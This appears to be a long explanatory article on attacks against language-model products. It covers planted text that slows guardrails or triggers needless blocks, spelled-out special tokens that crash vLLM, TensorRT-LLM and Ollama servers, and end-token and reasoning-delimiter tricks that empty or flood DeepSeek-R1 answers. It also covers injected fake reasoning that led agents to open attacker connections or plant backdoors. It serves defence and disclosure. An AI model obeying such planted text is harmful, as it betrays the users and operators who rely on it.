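The study's highest slowdown, 148-fold, comes from a single check. On average, the same type of attack made checks 8 times slower, and in legal tasks the analysis became only 1.3 times as long. For coding agents, the researchers write that a poisoned README file raises the guardrail's time on one task from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. The longer time is almost exactly 138 seconds multiplied by 25.9, the average increase in tokens, so it looks like a projection rather than a measurement.

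The ShieldAgent result is even weaker evidence of what planted text can do. This guardrail normally writes about 170 tokens and then produces its end token. The researchers forced it to continue past that point to get longer analyses. An attacker who can only write a web page cannot do this. The result arguably supports the opposite conclusion, that a guardrail trained to answer briefly is hard to delay with text alone.

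It's also unclear whether stronger models would solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues argue that stronger models make it worse because they follow the planted structure more faithfully. But when the researchers tried one attack text on several models in the web shop, GPT-4o mini slowed down 27.6-fold, while DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that reasons before it answers, slowed down only 6.9-fold. None of the tested models is among the strongest available now.

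The guardrail attack can also cause ordinary refusals. In the coding experiment, the agent's own model rates the risk of each action. It never gave a harmless action the highest rating without an attack, but it sometimes did when a README or configuration file contained the attack text. A system that blocks risky actions would then stop legitimate work, even with no time limit. A filter is unlikely to remove the text beforehand, since a common prompt injection detector put the probability that it was an attack below 0.1%.

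### Is it better to refuse?

The argument for refusing is that a stopped task usually does less harm than a hijacked agent. Suppose a hijacking does 1,000 times as much harm as a stopped task. Refusing is then the better choice if more than one in 1,000 suspicious texts would have led to a hijacking. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, attacks that used real special tokens to forge a change of speaker often succeeded more than 90% of the time. If an agent can spend money or delete files, it would be reckless to let such tokens through just to avoid an error message.

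This calculation treats the number of suspicious texts as fixed, but an attacker can produce as many as they like. If a string always causes a refusal, anyone who can write something the agent reads can stop the agent with almost no effort. The attacker could be a competitor, or the author of a malicious program who wants to keep an agent from examining the code. A website's owner might even use the string openly to keep agents away. Predictability makes the attack easier because the attacker can first test the string on their own copy of the product.

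A service can mostly avoid the dilemma for special tokens, because a tokeniser can encode a token's spelling as ordinary text and let the task continue. tiktoken's default error makes sense as a warning to developers, but much less sense in a finished product, where the person who sees it often didn't write the text and can't change the setting.

Safeguards have no equivalent solution, because they judge meaning and will sometimes be wrong. Developers can choose how much depends on each mistake. Zhou and colleagues argue that an attacker wins under any fixed rule for timeouts, since the agent either acts without a check or doesn't act. But the rule can differ between actions. In the web shop, a guardrail could let a product search continue after a timeout but block the payment. The attacker could then prevent the purchase, but couldn't make the agent pay without a check.

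## How can plain text crash the server that runs a model?

A rejected string usually stops one conversation. If the tokeniser turns the string into a real special token, the token reaches the inference server, where an error can stop software that hundreds of people share. Pengyu Ding, a doctoral student at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, and Ziteng Xu, a security engineer at Ant Group, demonstrated such crashes at Black Hat Europe in December 2025. They sent text-only messages that spelled out the placeholder token for an image or a video, which made the server look up the size of a picture that the message didn't include.

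### Why the server needs the size of a picture

A model that accepts images divides each picture into a grid and processes each cell much like a token of text. A placeholder token marks where the grid belongs in the prompt. The server also gives every token a position number, which the model uses to determine which tokens are near each other. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba that reads images and videos, each token has three such numbers, for time, height and width.

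In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a prompt has 12 tokens of text, a picture of 16 by 16 cells, and 12 more tokens of text, for a total of 280 tokens. The first piece of text has positions 0 to 11. The picture's rows and columns are each numbered 12 to 27, and the text after it has positions 28 to 39. With ordinary counting, the last token would be at position 279. The server therefore can't number the text after a picture until it knows the picture's height and width.

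### How the lookup fails in vLLM

The source code of vLLM from before the fix shows where things go wrong:

1. Someone sends a message without attachments, so the server's list of picture sizes is empty.
2. The tokeniser finds the spelling of an image placeholder in the text and inserts the real token. (Hugging Face's tokeniser software has an option that prevents this, but Ding and Xu estimate that almost no open model uses it.)
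3. Before the model runs, a function counts the placeholders in the prompt and finds one picture.
4. The function reads the first entry in the list of sizes. There is no first entry, so Python raises an `IndexError`, its standard error for a position that doesn't exist.
5. Nothing catches the error, and it reaches the engine, the part of vLLM that runs the model.

The count comes from the prompt and the sizes come from the attachments, but the function never checks that they match. They match in any normal request, which is probably why ordinary testing missed the bug.

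Harmless text can cause the same mismatch. NVIDIA's design note on training with such text gives the example of a programming exercise that happens to spell an image placeholder. The model fails because the placeholder has no picture data, so developers couldn't use the exercise for training. In NVIDIA's solution, the program that supplies the data marks which placeholders belong to real pictures, and the model treats the rest as ordinary tokens.

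vLLM's developers moved in a similar direction. In November 2025, DarkLight1337 (2025) proposed a change that would let later versions calculate positions from the recorded locations of real attachments, without searching the prompt again. If the server never searches the prompt for pictures, a spelled placeholder can't add one to the count.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-44222 in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It affects vLLM from version 0.6.1 up to, but not including, 0.20.0, according to CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2026-44222* (2026). The catalogue entry appeared on May 12, 2026, a week after the date on the advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) and about nine months after Ding and Xu reported the problem.

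Ding and Xu's talk already listed vLLM as fixed in December 2025, yet the official range of affected versions includes releases from well into 2026. An early fix may have covered only some models, or the advisory's range may be too wide. The test behind the advisory used version 0.10.0, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right. Operators can avoid the uncertainty by upgrading to 0.20.0 or later.

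vLLM is popular enough for this to matter. ecosyste.ms' *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* lists about 7.4 million downloads in a month. The number of vulnerable servers was certainly far smaller, because automated systems download the same package many times and the flaw only affects models that use this kind of position numbering for images or videos.

### A delayed crash in TensorRT-LLM

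TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference server, had a similar loop that counted placeholders and looked up sizes, but the failure took two requests. According to Ding and Xu, the first corrupts the server's internal state and the second crashes the worker, the process that controls the graphics processor (GPU).

Their error logs show part of what happened. A server processes a long prompt in chunks before it starts to write the answer. After the malicious request, TensorRT-LLM tried to move a request on to its next chunk when that request was no longer in the prompt-processing phase, and a consistency check failed. Later, a matrix multiplication on the GPU failed with an error that normally prevents the process from using the GPU until the process restarts.

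This makes the cause harder to find than in vLLM, where the error message includes the name of the function that failed. The GPU's error message includes a warning that the error may be reported during a later, unrelated operation. If an ordinary request can serve as the second request, the logs will show an innocent user's message at the moment of the crash, and blocking that user won't stop the attack.

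### Ollama and the search for something worse

Ollama, a program that people mostly use to run models on their own computers, crashed after a single text message to Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Ollama tried to access memory outside the area reserved for its data, and the operating system shut it down.

An out-of-bounds access can be more serious than an `IndexError`. Python checks that a list entry exists before reading it, so the worst result is usually a stopped program. Code without such a check may read or overwrite whatever is next in memory. Attackers have used such bugs in other software to steal data or take control of a computer. Ding and Xu warn that further exploitation may be possible, but they demonstrated only crashes.

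They also looked for a worse problem on shared services, a way to read or manipulate other users' conversations. They built a fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of unusual inputs and checks for unexpected behaviour, and found no such flaw. This is mildly reassuring, since an easy leak would probably have turned up. But the fuzzer had no access to the servers' code or memory, and could easily have missed a leak that needs precise timing or a rare combination of requests.

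### Placeholders that slow the server down

Placeholders can also keep a server busy without crashing it, as in CVE-2025-46560, an earlier flaw in vLLM. The flaw was in the code for Phi-4-multimodal, a Microsoft model that accepts images and audio. According to MITRE's *vLLM phi4mm* (2025), published on April 30, it affected versions from 0.8.0 up to but not including 0.8.5.

Each placeholder in the text stands for many tokens of image or audio data, so vLLM replaced it with a longer run of tokens. For each replacement, it built a new list from everything before the placeholder, the new tokens and everything after it. A prompt with 1,000 placeholders therefore made vLLM copy the whole prompt 1,000 times.

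Suppose a prompt consists of n placeholders and each expands to m tokens. The list starts with n entries and grows by m − 1 at each step, so the program copies about

n² × (m + 1) / 2

entries in total. Doubling n quadruples the work. For 10,000 placeholders that each expand to a single token, the formula gives 100 million copied entries, the same as the estimate in Corgea's *phi4mm*, which reproduces the advisory. If each placeholder expands to ten tokens, the figure is 550 million, although the finished list has only 100,000 entries.

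The measurements in the advisory follow this pattern:

| Input size | Time in seconds | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | |
| 200 | 0.007 | 3.5 times |
| 400 | 0.028 | 4.0 times |
| 800 | 0.136 | 4.9 times |
| 1,600 | 0.616 | 4.5 times |
| 3,200 | 2.707 | 4.4 times |
| 6,400 | 11.854 | 4.4 times |

At this rate, doubling the number of placeholders again, to 12,800, would raise the time to roughly 50 seconds. The growth is quadratic, though the advisory describes it as quadratic in one place and exponential in another. Exponential growth would be far worse, because each fixed increase in the number of placeholders would multiply the time by the same factor.

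The recommended fix is for the program to go through the prompt once and write each token, or its replacement, to the end of a new list. Doubling the length of the prompt then only doubles the work.

This flaw was harder to exploit through a web page than the crash. The page would have needed thousands of placeholders instead of one, and a limit on the length of tool results might have cut them off. The agent would also have had to use one particular model, running on one of a few versions of vLLM.

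### When does one request harm everyone?

The advisory reproduced in OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026) describes two outcomes of the vLLM crash. The sender may just get error code 500, the standard web code for a server fault. In some deployments, the worker exits, and the service has less capacity until someone restarts it by hand.

Whether an error stops one request or the whole server depends on where it occurs and what catches it. If a program fails while preparing a single request, it can discard that request and continue with the others. But an inference server runs many requests together in a batch, because a GPU works much more efficiently that way. In vLLM, the failed lookup happens inside the engine's main step, when it updates its records and prepares the batch for the model. An uncaught error here can end the process that is also generating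 answers for other users.

NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, describes another vLLM bug, this one in an optional method for speeding up generation. If any request in a batch used a repetition penalty, a common setting that makes a model less likely to repeat itself, the whole shared engine crashed. A user could cause this by accident, without sending a special token.

Suppose a service has four workers, each handling 100 requests at once, and a crashed worker needs three minutes to reload its model. One malicious message interrupts 100 answers and removes a quarter of the capacity for three minutes. If the attacker can reach a different worker each time, four messages every three minutes keep the whole service down. Many rate limits would allow this, since it takes only 80 messages an hour. If the workers don't restart automatically, four messages are enough to keep the service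 down until an engineer intervenes. Operators can reduce the damage by isolating workers, so that a crash caused by one customer doesn't affect another's requests.

### What the vendors did

Ding and Xu confirmed effects on six inference frameworks and on cloud platforms including Google Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, NVIDIA NIM, Meta AI, Hugging Face and OpenRouter. In their talk, they also showed a failure at SiliconFlow, another hosting service. They reported that the whole engine crashed in some products, while in others only the sender lost service.

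The table gives the responses they had received by the time of the talk.

| Product or company | Reported | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Google | July 2025 | Fixed |
| Microsoft | August 2025 | Fixed |
| NVIDIA | August 2025 | Fixed |
| Meta | August 2025 | Self-inflicted denial of service |
| vLLM | August 2025 | Fixed |
| TensorRT-LLM | August 2025 | No response |
| SGLang | August 2025 | No response |
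| Hugging Face TGI | August 2025 | No response |
| Ollama | August 2025 | No response |
| MLX | August 2025 | Not a vulnerability |

SGLang and TGI are open-source inference servers, and MLX is Apple's framework for running models on Macs. NVIDIA appears twice because it fixed its cloud service but hadn't replied about TensorRT-LLM, which it also develops. The cloud fix doesn't help companies that run TensorRT-LLM on their own machines.

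A missing reply doesn't prove that a product stayed vulnerable, because developers sometimes fix a bug without answering the person who reported it. The responses for SGLang, TGI, Ollama and MLX are a year old, and the projects may have changed the relevant code since.

In December 2025, NVIDIA accepted a contribution to TensorRT-LLM by Nekofish-L (2025), *fix error when processing batches containing both text and mm data*, which prevents errors when a request lacks the image data that the server expects. That seems similar to the flaw in the talk, but the contribution was meant for batches that mix ordinary text requests with image requests. In its *Security Bulletin* (2026), NVIDIA told users in May to install version 1.2.1.

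In July, MITRE's *CVE-2026-47475* (2026) recorded another denial-of-service flaw in TensorRT-LLM, which lets an attacker make one of the program's consistency checks fail. Ding and Xu's first request had also ended in a failed check, but programs contain many such checks, so the similarity doesn't show that the two flaws are the same. An operator who wants to be sure has to test an isolated copy of the current version.

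### Is it only self-inflicted?

Meta's answer makes sense for a simple chatbot, where a user who types such a string stops only their own chat. Security teams receive many such reports, and treating each as a vulnerability would take time from more serious problems.

The answer doesn't cover a crash that reaches a shared engine. It also doesn't cover a string the user never wrote, which even a chatbot can encounter when it summarises a web page. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA fixed their services, which suggests they thought the problem was worth the effort, although a company may also fix a crash simply because it's a bug.

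MLX's position is easier to defend because MLX is a framework that developers build into other programs, and the person running the model often owns the computer. One could argue that the application should check its input. But a framework is better placed to notice that a prompt refers to a missing picture. Each model has its own placeholders, and the software that loads the model has a list of them, while the application's developer usually doesn't. The framework could then return an ordinary error, so that the application could remove the text and continue.

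### High or medium severity?

The vLLM advisory rates the flaw as high severity and says that an attacker doesn't need to log in. But its score of 6.5 out of 10 is medium, and is calculated for an attacker with a basic account. CIRCL lists both this score and NIST's score of 7.5, which is high and is calculated for an attacker with no account.

Both scores use CVSS, a standard formula for rating software flaws. For this flaw, the formula adds 3.6 points for impact (a serious loss of availability, but no stolen or altered data) to a value for how easy the attack is:

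8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × privileges × interaction

The factor 0.85 is for an attack over the network, and 0.77 is for an attack that needs no special conditions. The privileges factor is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and 0.62 if they need a basic one. The interaction factor is 0.85 if no other person has to act and 0.62 otherwise. The formula rounds the sum up to one decimal place.

| Situation | Privileges | Interaction | Ease of attack | Score |
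|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker has an account | 0.62 | 0.85 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Anyone can send requests | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| A user sends an agent to the attacker's page | 0.85 | 0.62 | 2.8 | 6.5 |

The scores differ only on whether an attacker needs to authenticate, which depends on the installation. In the advisory's test, the server started without an access key and accepted a request from anyone who could reach it, so "unauthenticated" was accurate there. A commercial API normally requires a key, which fits the lower score.

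The last row of the table describes the typical attack on an agent, though it isn't part of the official record. The attacker needs no account because the agent uses its owner's, but someone has to send the agent to the page, so the score is again 6.5. If the agent browses or reads incoming email on its own, no user has to do anything, and 7.5 seems more appropriate.

The impact value is just as debatable. Both official scores are based on a serious loss of availability, which is right if the worker stays down until someone restarts it. If the sender only gets an error and other users are unaffected, a low impact rating would be more accurate, and the score would drop to 5.3 even if the attack requires no account. An operator can learn more by testing what happens to other requests during a crash than by choosing between 6.5 and 7.5.

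Severity scores for the 2025 flaw also differ depending on whether the attacker is assumed to need an account. MITRE scores it 6.5, assuming a basic account is needed. cvelogic's *vLLM phi4mm* lists 3.9 for ease of attack, which corresponds to needing no account and a score of 7.5. Red Hat's record of the 2026 flaw, *vLLM* (2026), rates its severity as high.

There is little sign that anyone has used the 2026 flaw in a real attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, but its assessment dates from May 13, 2026, the day after the catalogue entry appeared. A statistical model cited by ecosyste.ms puts the probability of exploitation in the near future well below 1%. Such models depend partly on signs of attacks against known flaws. Those signs could be easy to miss here, because a single text message that makes a server restart may leave nothing more suspicious than an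 `IndexError` in a log.

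## How can a model be made to end its answer too early or leave it empty?

Unlike a server crash, an answer that ends too early may leave no error in the log, because the server handles the request normally and reports success. To end an ordinary chat model's answer early, an attacker has to get the model to write the end token. Models that reason before they answer have another weak point, the delimiter between the reasoning and the answer. If it is missing or misplaced, the user can get an empty answer or the wrong text.

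### How planted text muted Bing Chat

In 2023, Twitter users reported that Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search assistant, couldn't repeat the end-of-text token. When they asked for a sentence with the token in the middle, it didn't finish the sentence. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, used this behavior in an attack they called "muting". They planted an instruction on a web page telling Bing Chat to begin every sentence with the token. It then often returned its search results as links without any text.

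The page was a file on the researchers' own computer. Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar in which Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open, including comments in the page's code that the browser doesn't display. The researchers put their prompts in these comments, so a visitor would have seen nothing unusual. They didn't measure success rates and reported only that muting "often" worked. It took little skill, though, as many of their attack prompts worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes.

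Most likely, the token ended the answer before the first word, and the links came from another part of the product. But the researchers could only observe Bing Chat from outside, so they couldn't confirm this.

Muting works only if the model follows the instruction. Researchers have also made models output an end token immediately by using optimised text, which doesn't need to contain a readable instruction.

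### How GPT-4 changed the subject

In July 2023, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini was using GPT-4 to write code for GPT-2's tokeniser when it started writing about obesity. His blog post *Little Bobby* (Carlini, 2023) traces the change of subject to the end-of-text token. GPT-4 ignored the token when it was in his message, but when GPT-4 wrote the token itself, it stopped answering his question and began an unrelated document.

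Carlini could only guess at the cause. GPT-4 had probably learned from a large collection of documents separated by the end-of-text token. OpenAI then trained it on conversations, which may have ended with a different token. If the server stopped only at that second token, GPT-4 would have kept writing after the end-of-text token, probably on an unrelated subject, because an unrelated document usually came next in its training data.

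The same token therefore made one product return an empty answer and another change the subject. Both ran on GPT-4, so the difference was probably in the surrounding software. For an agent, the change of subject could be the worse failure, because a harness can easily check for an empty answer, but a fluent text about obesity looks like a completed task.

Carlini reported the bug to OpenAI, which wasn't worried that anyone would exploit it. He agreed that it was "not really an exploit", but described how it could affect a chatbot whose developer automatically inserts other people's data into the prompt.

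### Why filtering the input did not help

Carlini's request got past the input handling because he gave GPT-4 the token with spaces in it and asked it to remove them. An input filter couldn't find the exact string because it first appeared in GPT-4's output. Greshake and colleagues similarly tried a version of muting that disguised the token. Bing Chat's filters also seemed to miss the pages the model read, checking only what the user typed and what the model wrote.

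A longer list of forbidden strings wouldn't solve this, since there are many ways to describe a short string to a model. The server can block the token more reliably because it has the ID of every token the model generates. If conversations have their own end token, the server can set the probability of the end-of-text token to zero so that the model never generates it. The server can't do this with the token that normally ends an answer, because the answer would then continue until it reached the output cap.

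Microsoft has since replaced Bing Chat with Copilot, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 with newer models, so neither case is evidence about current products.

### How software finds the answer

A reasoning model, such as the open model DeepSeek-R1 that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers. It generates one sequence: the reasoning, a closing delimiter, the answer and the end token. A program called a parser then splits the sequence into a reasoning field and an answer field, and most applications use only the answer field.

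vLLM's parser for DeepSeek-R1 splits the output at the first closing delimiter. The table shows what this rule does with different outputs.

| Closing delimiter in the output | Reasoning field | Answer field |
|---|---|---|
| In the usual place | The reasoning | The answer |
| Missing | Everything | Empty |
| Too early | The first part of the reasoning | The rest of the reasoning, then the answer |
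| At the very end | The reasoning | Empty |

DeepSeek-R1 doesn't generate an opening delimiter, so the parser has to treat every output as starting with reasoning. If the model leaves out the closing delimiter, a single token, the parser classifies even a complete and correct answer as reasoning and leaves the answer field empty.

Other parsers follow different rules. When the server returns the output in one piece, vLLM's parser for GLM-4.5 models puts all of it in the answer field if either delimiter is missing. When the server streams the output, the parser treats everything after an opening delimiter as reasoning until a closing one appears. If the model opens its reasoning but never closes it, an application that streams the output gets an empty answer, while one that receives the same output in one piece gets an answer full of reasoning.

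The DeepSeek-R1 parser has a similar inconsistency. It looks for the delimiter's text in a complete output but for its token ID in a streamed one. If the model quotes the delimiter from a tutorial and spells it in ordinary tokens, the parser would split the complete output at the quotation but not the streamed one.

Empty answers also occur without an attacker. In the forum thread *Qwen3.5 only output reasoning and no content*, a user asked a small Qwen model from Alibaba where the 2020 World Series was played. The model named one stadium after another, rejected each, and wrote that it was stuck in a loop. Its output broke off mid-reasoning, apparently at the 3,000-token cap. The application received no answer because the model had not written one, although the user suspected the parser.

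### An empty answer from the model's own reasoning

Three papers from 2025 examine how an attacker could cause such failures in DeepSeek-R1. *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) first found the effect by accident, while testing whether reasoning models notice a wrong digit in a calculation. The researchers took DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about a maths problem, changed a digit in the result, and gave the text back to the model as its previous thought. For some word problems, DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a fairly complete solution in the reasoning field but returned an empty answer.

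The changed digit was unnecessary. It was enough to ask DeepSeek-R1 a question and submit its reasoning as the next prompt. The researchers write that an empty answer was extremely likely for the problems they chose, but they give no rate and used only six word problems. DeepSeek-R1 apparently failed to answer three of the six, since the researchers left those three out of a comparison of reasoning times.

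An agent could trigger this failure without an attacker. A harness does much the same as the researchers did if it saves the reasoning from one step and includes it in a later prompt, or passes it to another agent running on the same model.

### Shorter attack texts

The reasoning about a word problem could exceed 5,000 tokens, which makes an attack expensive and conspicuous. Cui, Cai and Wang (2025) found in *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* that plain arithmetic works too, although the earlier paper had suggested otherwise. Their program generated a random calculation, had DeepSeek-R1 solve it and submitted the reasoning as a new prompt. If the answer was empty, it kept the reasoning as an attack text. It needed 125 attempts to collect 100 texts, 25 for each of the four basic operations. The subtraction texts were the shortest, averaging about 2,600 tokens.

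The researchers then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, shorten the texts by cutting repetitive steps and keeping the results and self-checks. The shortened texts were roughly 60% of their original length and still averaged over 2,000 tokens. The researchers ran each text three times, and the shortened subtraction texts produced an empty answer in 49 of 75 runs (65.33%). Shortening made the subtraction texts more effective but made the multiplication and division texts much less effective. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, but it suggests that length alone doesn't determine whether the attack works.

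The 65.33% may be too high for a real application, where the attack text would follow a user's question. The researchers left the question out of their tests because they expected a few extra words to make almost no difference next to such a long text. But Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, later cut an attack text to 723 tokens by hand and found that it worked on its own, but that DeepSeek-R1 answered as usual when a normal question came first.

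The researchers also largely prevented the failure by starting DeepSeek-R1's output with a single space, which DeepSeek's API lets developers do. The model then generally gave a normal answer, probably because the API counts whatever follows such a prefix as part of the answer.

### A missing delimiter, not an early one

Cui, Cai and Wang suspected that the attack text made DeepSeek-R1 write the closing delimiter too early. In their view, the model skips the reasoning and its answer ends up in the reasoning field, so it has nothing left to write in the answer field.

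Some evidence supports this. With the attack text in the output prefix instead of the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 often continued the reasoning, wrote the delimiter and then gave a normal answer. These cases show that the attack text could lead the model to write a delimiter, but they don't explain why the answer is empty when the text is in the user's message.

Cui and Zuo tested the explanation and rejected it. They first got DeepSeek-R1 to write the delimiter early. The reasoning field ended at the delimiter, and the reasoning continued in the answer field. An early delimiter therefore puts too much text in the answer field rather than too little.

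They also set a very low limit on answer length. If the text in the reasoning field had really been the answer, this limit should have shortened it, but the text stayed about as long as before.

Finally, they took the reasoning from a failed run and asked DeepSeek-R1 to continue it. The model added nothing, as if the text were already complete. When they added the missing closing delimiter to the same reasoning, the model wrote a coherent answer. This is the most convincing of the three tests because adding the delimiter was enough to fix the failure.

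The attack text thus seems to stop DeepSeek-R1 from writing the closing delimiter. The model finishes its reasoning and then writes the end token, so the parser classifies everything as reasoning. Cui and Zuo present these tests as examples without saying how often they repeated them, so this explanation could be incomplete. They also don't explain why the attack text has this effect. DeepSeek-R1 may be copying the pattern in the attack text, which is a long example of reasoning that ends without the delimiter because the API returns reasoning without it.

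### Reasoning that spills into the answer

In another attack by Cui and Zuo, injected text gets DeepSeek-R1 to write the delimiter almost immediately. The text also gives the model a vague cryptography problem, which leads to very long reasoning. This reasoning continues in the answer field until it reaches the length cap.

Suppose the model would normally write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, which fits easily under a 4,000-token cap on the answer. If the delimiter that ends the reasoning appears after 50 tokens, the other 9,950 tokens of reasoning go into the answer field, and the API cuts the text off before the real answer begins. With a cap of 16,000 tokens, the answer would arrive, but only after a long and confusing stretch of reasoning.

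The injected text has only 109 tokens, about 5% of the length of the earlier attack texts. Cui and Zuo appended it to 50 questions from each of three datasets: StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps), GSM8K (school maths) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). They tested two deployments of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's own API and Volcano Engine, the cloud platform of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. They used three measures of success:

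| Measure | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Basic | The reasoning field has fewer than 50 tokens and is shorter than the answer field |
| Perfect | The answer field comes within 20 tokens of the cap or exceeds it |
| Fundamental | The answer field doesn't contain the correct answer |

Under ideal conditions, the attack succeeded on the fundamental measure in 96.33% of cases on average, which would be 289 of 300 combinations of question and deployment. Lower token caps made the attack more effective, but even with a cap of 5,000 tokens, the reasoning sometimes filled the whole answer field. The attack was somewhat less effective on AQuA than on the other two datasets.

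Cui and Zuo compare their 96.33% with 65% for the earlier method, but the 65% counts only empty answers. The 96.33% counts every answer without the correct solution, including any that DeepSeek-R1 would have got wrong without an attack. A fair comparison would subtract that baseline error rate. The fundamental measure behind the 96.33% can also miss successful attacks. It counts an attack as a failure if the output is thousands of tokens of reasoning that happen to mention the right number, even though a program that expects a short answer can't use that text.

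The attack also benefited from an unusual rule in DeepSeek's API, where the cap applied only to the answer and users couldn't limit the reasoning. In vLLM the cap covers everything the model generates, which is why Qwen3.5 could use up 3,000 tokens without answering. Under such a rule, a misplaced delimiter only moves the reasoning into the wrong field, without using up the cap any sooner. The vague problem would still do harm by making the reasoning longer.

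A full answer field is harder to recognise as a failure than an empty one, although the finish reason should show when an answer has reached the cap. Another clue is often a stray delimiter on its own line in the answer. DeepSeek-R1 tends to write the delimiter again when it actually finishes reasoning, and the parser splits only at the first one, so the later one stays in the answer.

### The same model with different delimiters

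The attack needed a different delimiter depending on who hosted the model. Cui and Zuo first identified one that worked on DeepSeek's website and API. It had no effect on Volcano Engine or on Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, so they had to find another. The hosts also handled the 4,000-token cap differently, with DeepSeek's API often exceeding it and Volcano Engine keeping to it.

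This gives operators little protection, since there were only two delimiters to try. But it means that a developer who tries a known attack string on one host and sees a normal answer can't conclude that the same model is safe on other hosts.

DeepSeek's published tokeniser converts the delimiter on DeepSeek's own service into 11 ordinary tokens, unlike the special tokens in the earlier examples, which each have one reserved number. Encoding special tokens as ordinary text would therefore not protect against this delimiter.

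### Does an early delimiter stop the reasoning in other models?

Developers sometimes insert the delimiter that closes a model's reasoning, to save computation when the model already seems confident in its answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination*, tested this on four open models, using two existing methods for choosing when to stop the reasoning. They counted how often the model later wrote a second closing delimiter, which usually meant that it had continued reasoning in the answer field.

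| Model | Second delimiter, first method | Second delimiter, other method |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

Answers with a second delimiter were usually more than twice as long as the others, and more than ten times as long for QwQ-32B under the second method. How often a second delimiter appeared depended on how much of the reasoning the software had cut. On maths problems, R1-Distill-14B never produced one when it had ended its reasoning by itself, but did so in about 40% of cases when the software had cut 90% or more of the reasoning.

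This study involved no attacker, but it supports Cui and Zuo's account of how reasoning spills over. Their attack places the delimiter within roughly the first 50 tokens, when almost all of the reasoning is still to come. The study also suggests that the effect varies greatly between models, since two models with 14 billion parameters gave very different results. An attack that works on DeepSeek-R1 could fail on a model that stops reasoning at the delimiter.

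An answer can still be correct when reasoning spills into it. In the 99 affected maths problems for R1-Distill-14B under the first method, the final result was correct 91.9% of the time, because the researchers' program looked for the last result in the text. When they made the model pay more attention to the inserted delimiter, it wrote a second one in only 19.2% of these cases, but its accuracy fell to 79.8%, apparently because it still needed the extra reasoning. An application with a high output cap and a tolerant way of finding the result could therefore handle an overflow that would make a stricter one fail.

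### What is known about the models of 2026?

No published experiment seems to have tested muting, the empty-answer attack or the overflow attack on a model released in 2026. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports denial-of-service tests on ten models, but its attack lengthens the reasoning instead of removing the answer.

In the closest experiment, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (*I Think, Therefore I Attack*, November 2026) inserted text that imitates a model's reasoning, with and without delimiters around it. They first tested whether this text would make a model reveal customer data it had been told to protect. GLM-5.3-Flash revealed data in 13.4% of runs with delimiters and 3.8% without. The difference was smaller for one Qwen3.8 model and could be due to chance for another.

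In a test with agents, researchers hid such text in a business document that the agent had to summarise. The text told the agent to open a connection to an attacker's server or to put a backdoor into a program. When the text imitated MiniMax-M2.5's own reasoning, that model carried out these tasks in 42% and 50% of runs with delimiters, and in 8% and 10% without. The same tasks never succeeded when written as ordinary instructions. GLM-5.2 was much more resistant, carrying out the tasks in at most 16% of runs.

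These are hijacking attacks, and the researchers didn't count empty or misplaced answers. But the results show that reasoning delimiters in a stranger's document can still influence recent models. Changing the format may not remove the effect, since GLM-5.3-Flash reacted most strongly to the older delimiters even though the GLM-5 family keeps reasoning and answers in separate channels.

The software also still differs. NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo, its system for running models on many servers, lists separate parsers for the main model families. The parsers for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 treat the output as reasoning from the first token, so a missing closing delimiter could leave the answer empty there too. The parser for DeepSeek V4 does this only after an opening delimiter. To find out whether a current model is vulnerable, an operator has to test it with the parser and host that the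 agent uses, and count empty answers as well as wrong ones.

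## How can a model be kept from ending its answer?

When a model never generates the end token, its answer runs to the output cap and breaks off at an arbitrary point. The user waits, pays for every token and often gets nothing usable. To cause this, an attacker has to make the end token unlikely at every step, which is harder than making it likely once.

### How the end token's probability determines the length

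Let h(t) be the probability that the model writes the end token at step t if it hasn't done so before. An answer gets past n tokens only if the model writes some other token n times in a row:

P(more than n tokens) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

If a model has the same probability h of ending its answer at every token, the average length is 1/h tokens, so a probability of 1% gives an average of 100 tokens. For an even chance of getting past 16,384 tokens, h can be no higher than about 1 in 24,000.

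In normal answers, h, the probability that the next token ends the answer, is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and rises sharply when the answer is complete. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, measured an average of 128 tokens for Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-chat, and the longest of 50 answers had 178. If h were a constant 1/128, the chance that all 50 answers would stay within 178 tokens would be less than one in a million. An attack has to keep h from rising when the answer is complete.

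### How LLaMA-2 came to write 6,019 tokens

Geiping and colleagues used a white-box search to find a 64-token text that would keep LLaMA-2 writing. The search worked best when its goal was to make the model start its answer by repeating a short greeting 24 times, which was simpler than directly lowering the end token's probability. Once the model had left the usual chat format, it wrote endless gibberish, probably because gibberish never looks complete.

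The average length rose 47-fold, from 128 to 6,019 tokens. If the average length is 1/h, where h is the average chance of ending at each token, then h fell from 0.78% to 0.017%. When the model always chose the most likely token instead of sampling, the average length was 14,613 tokens.

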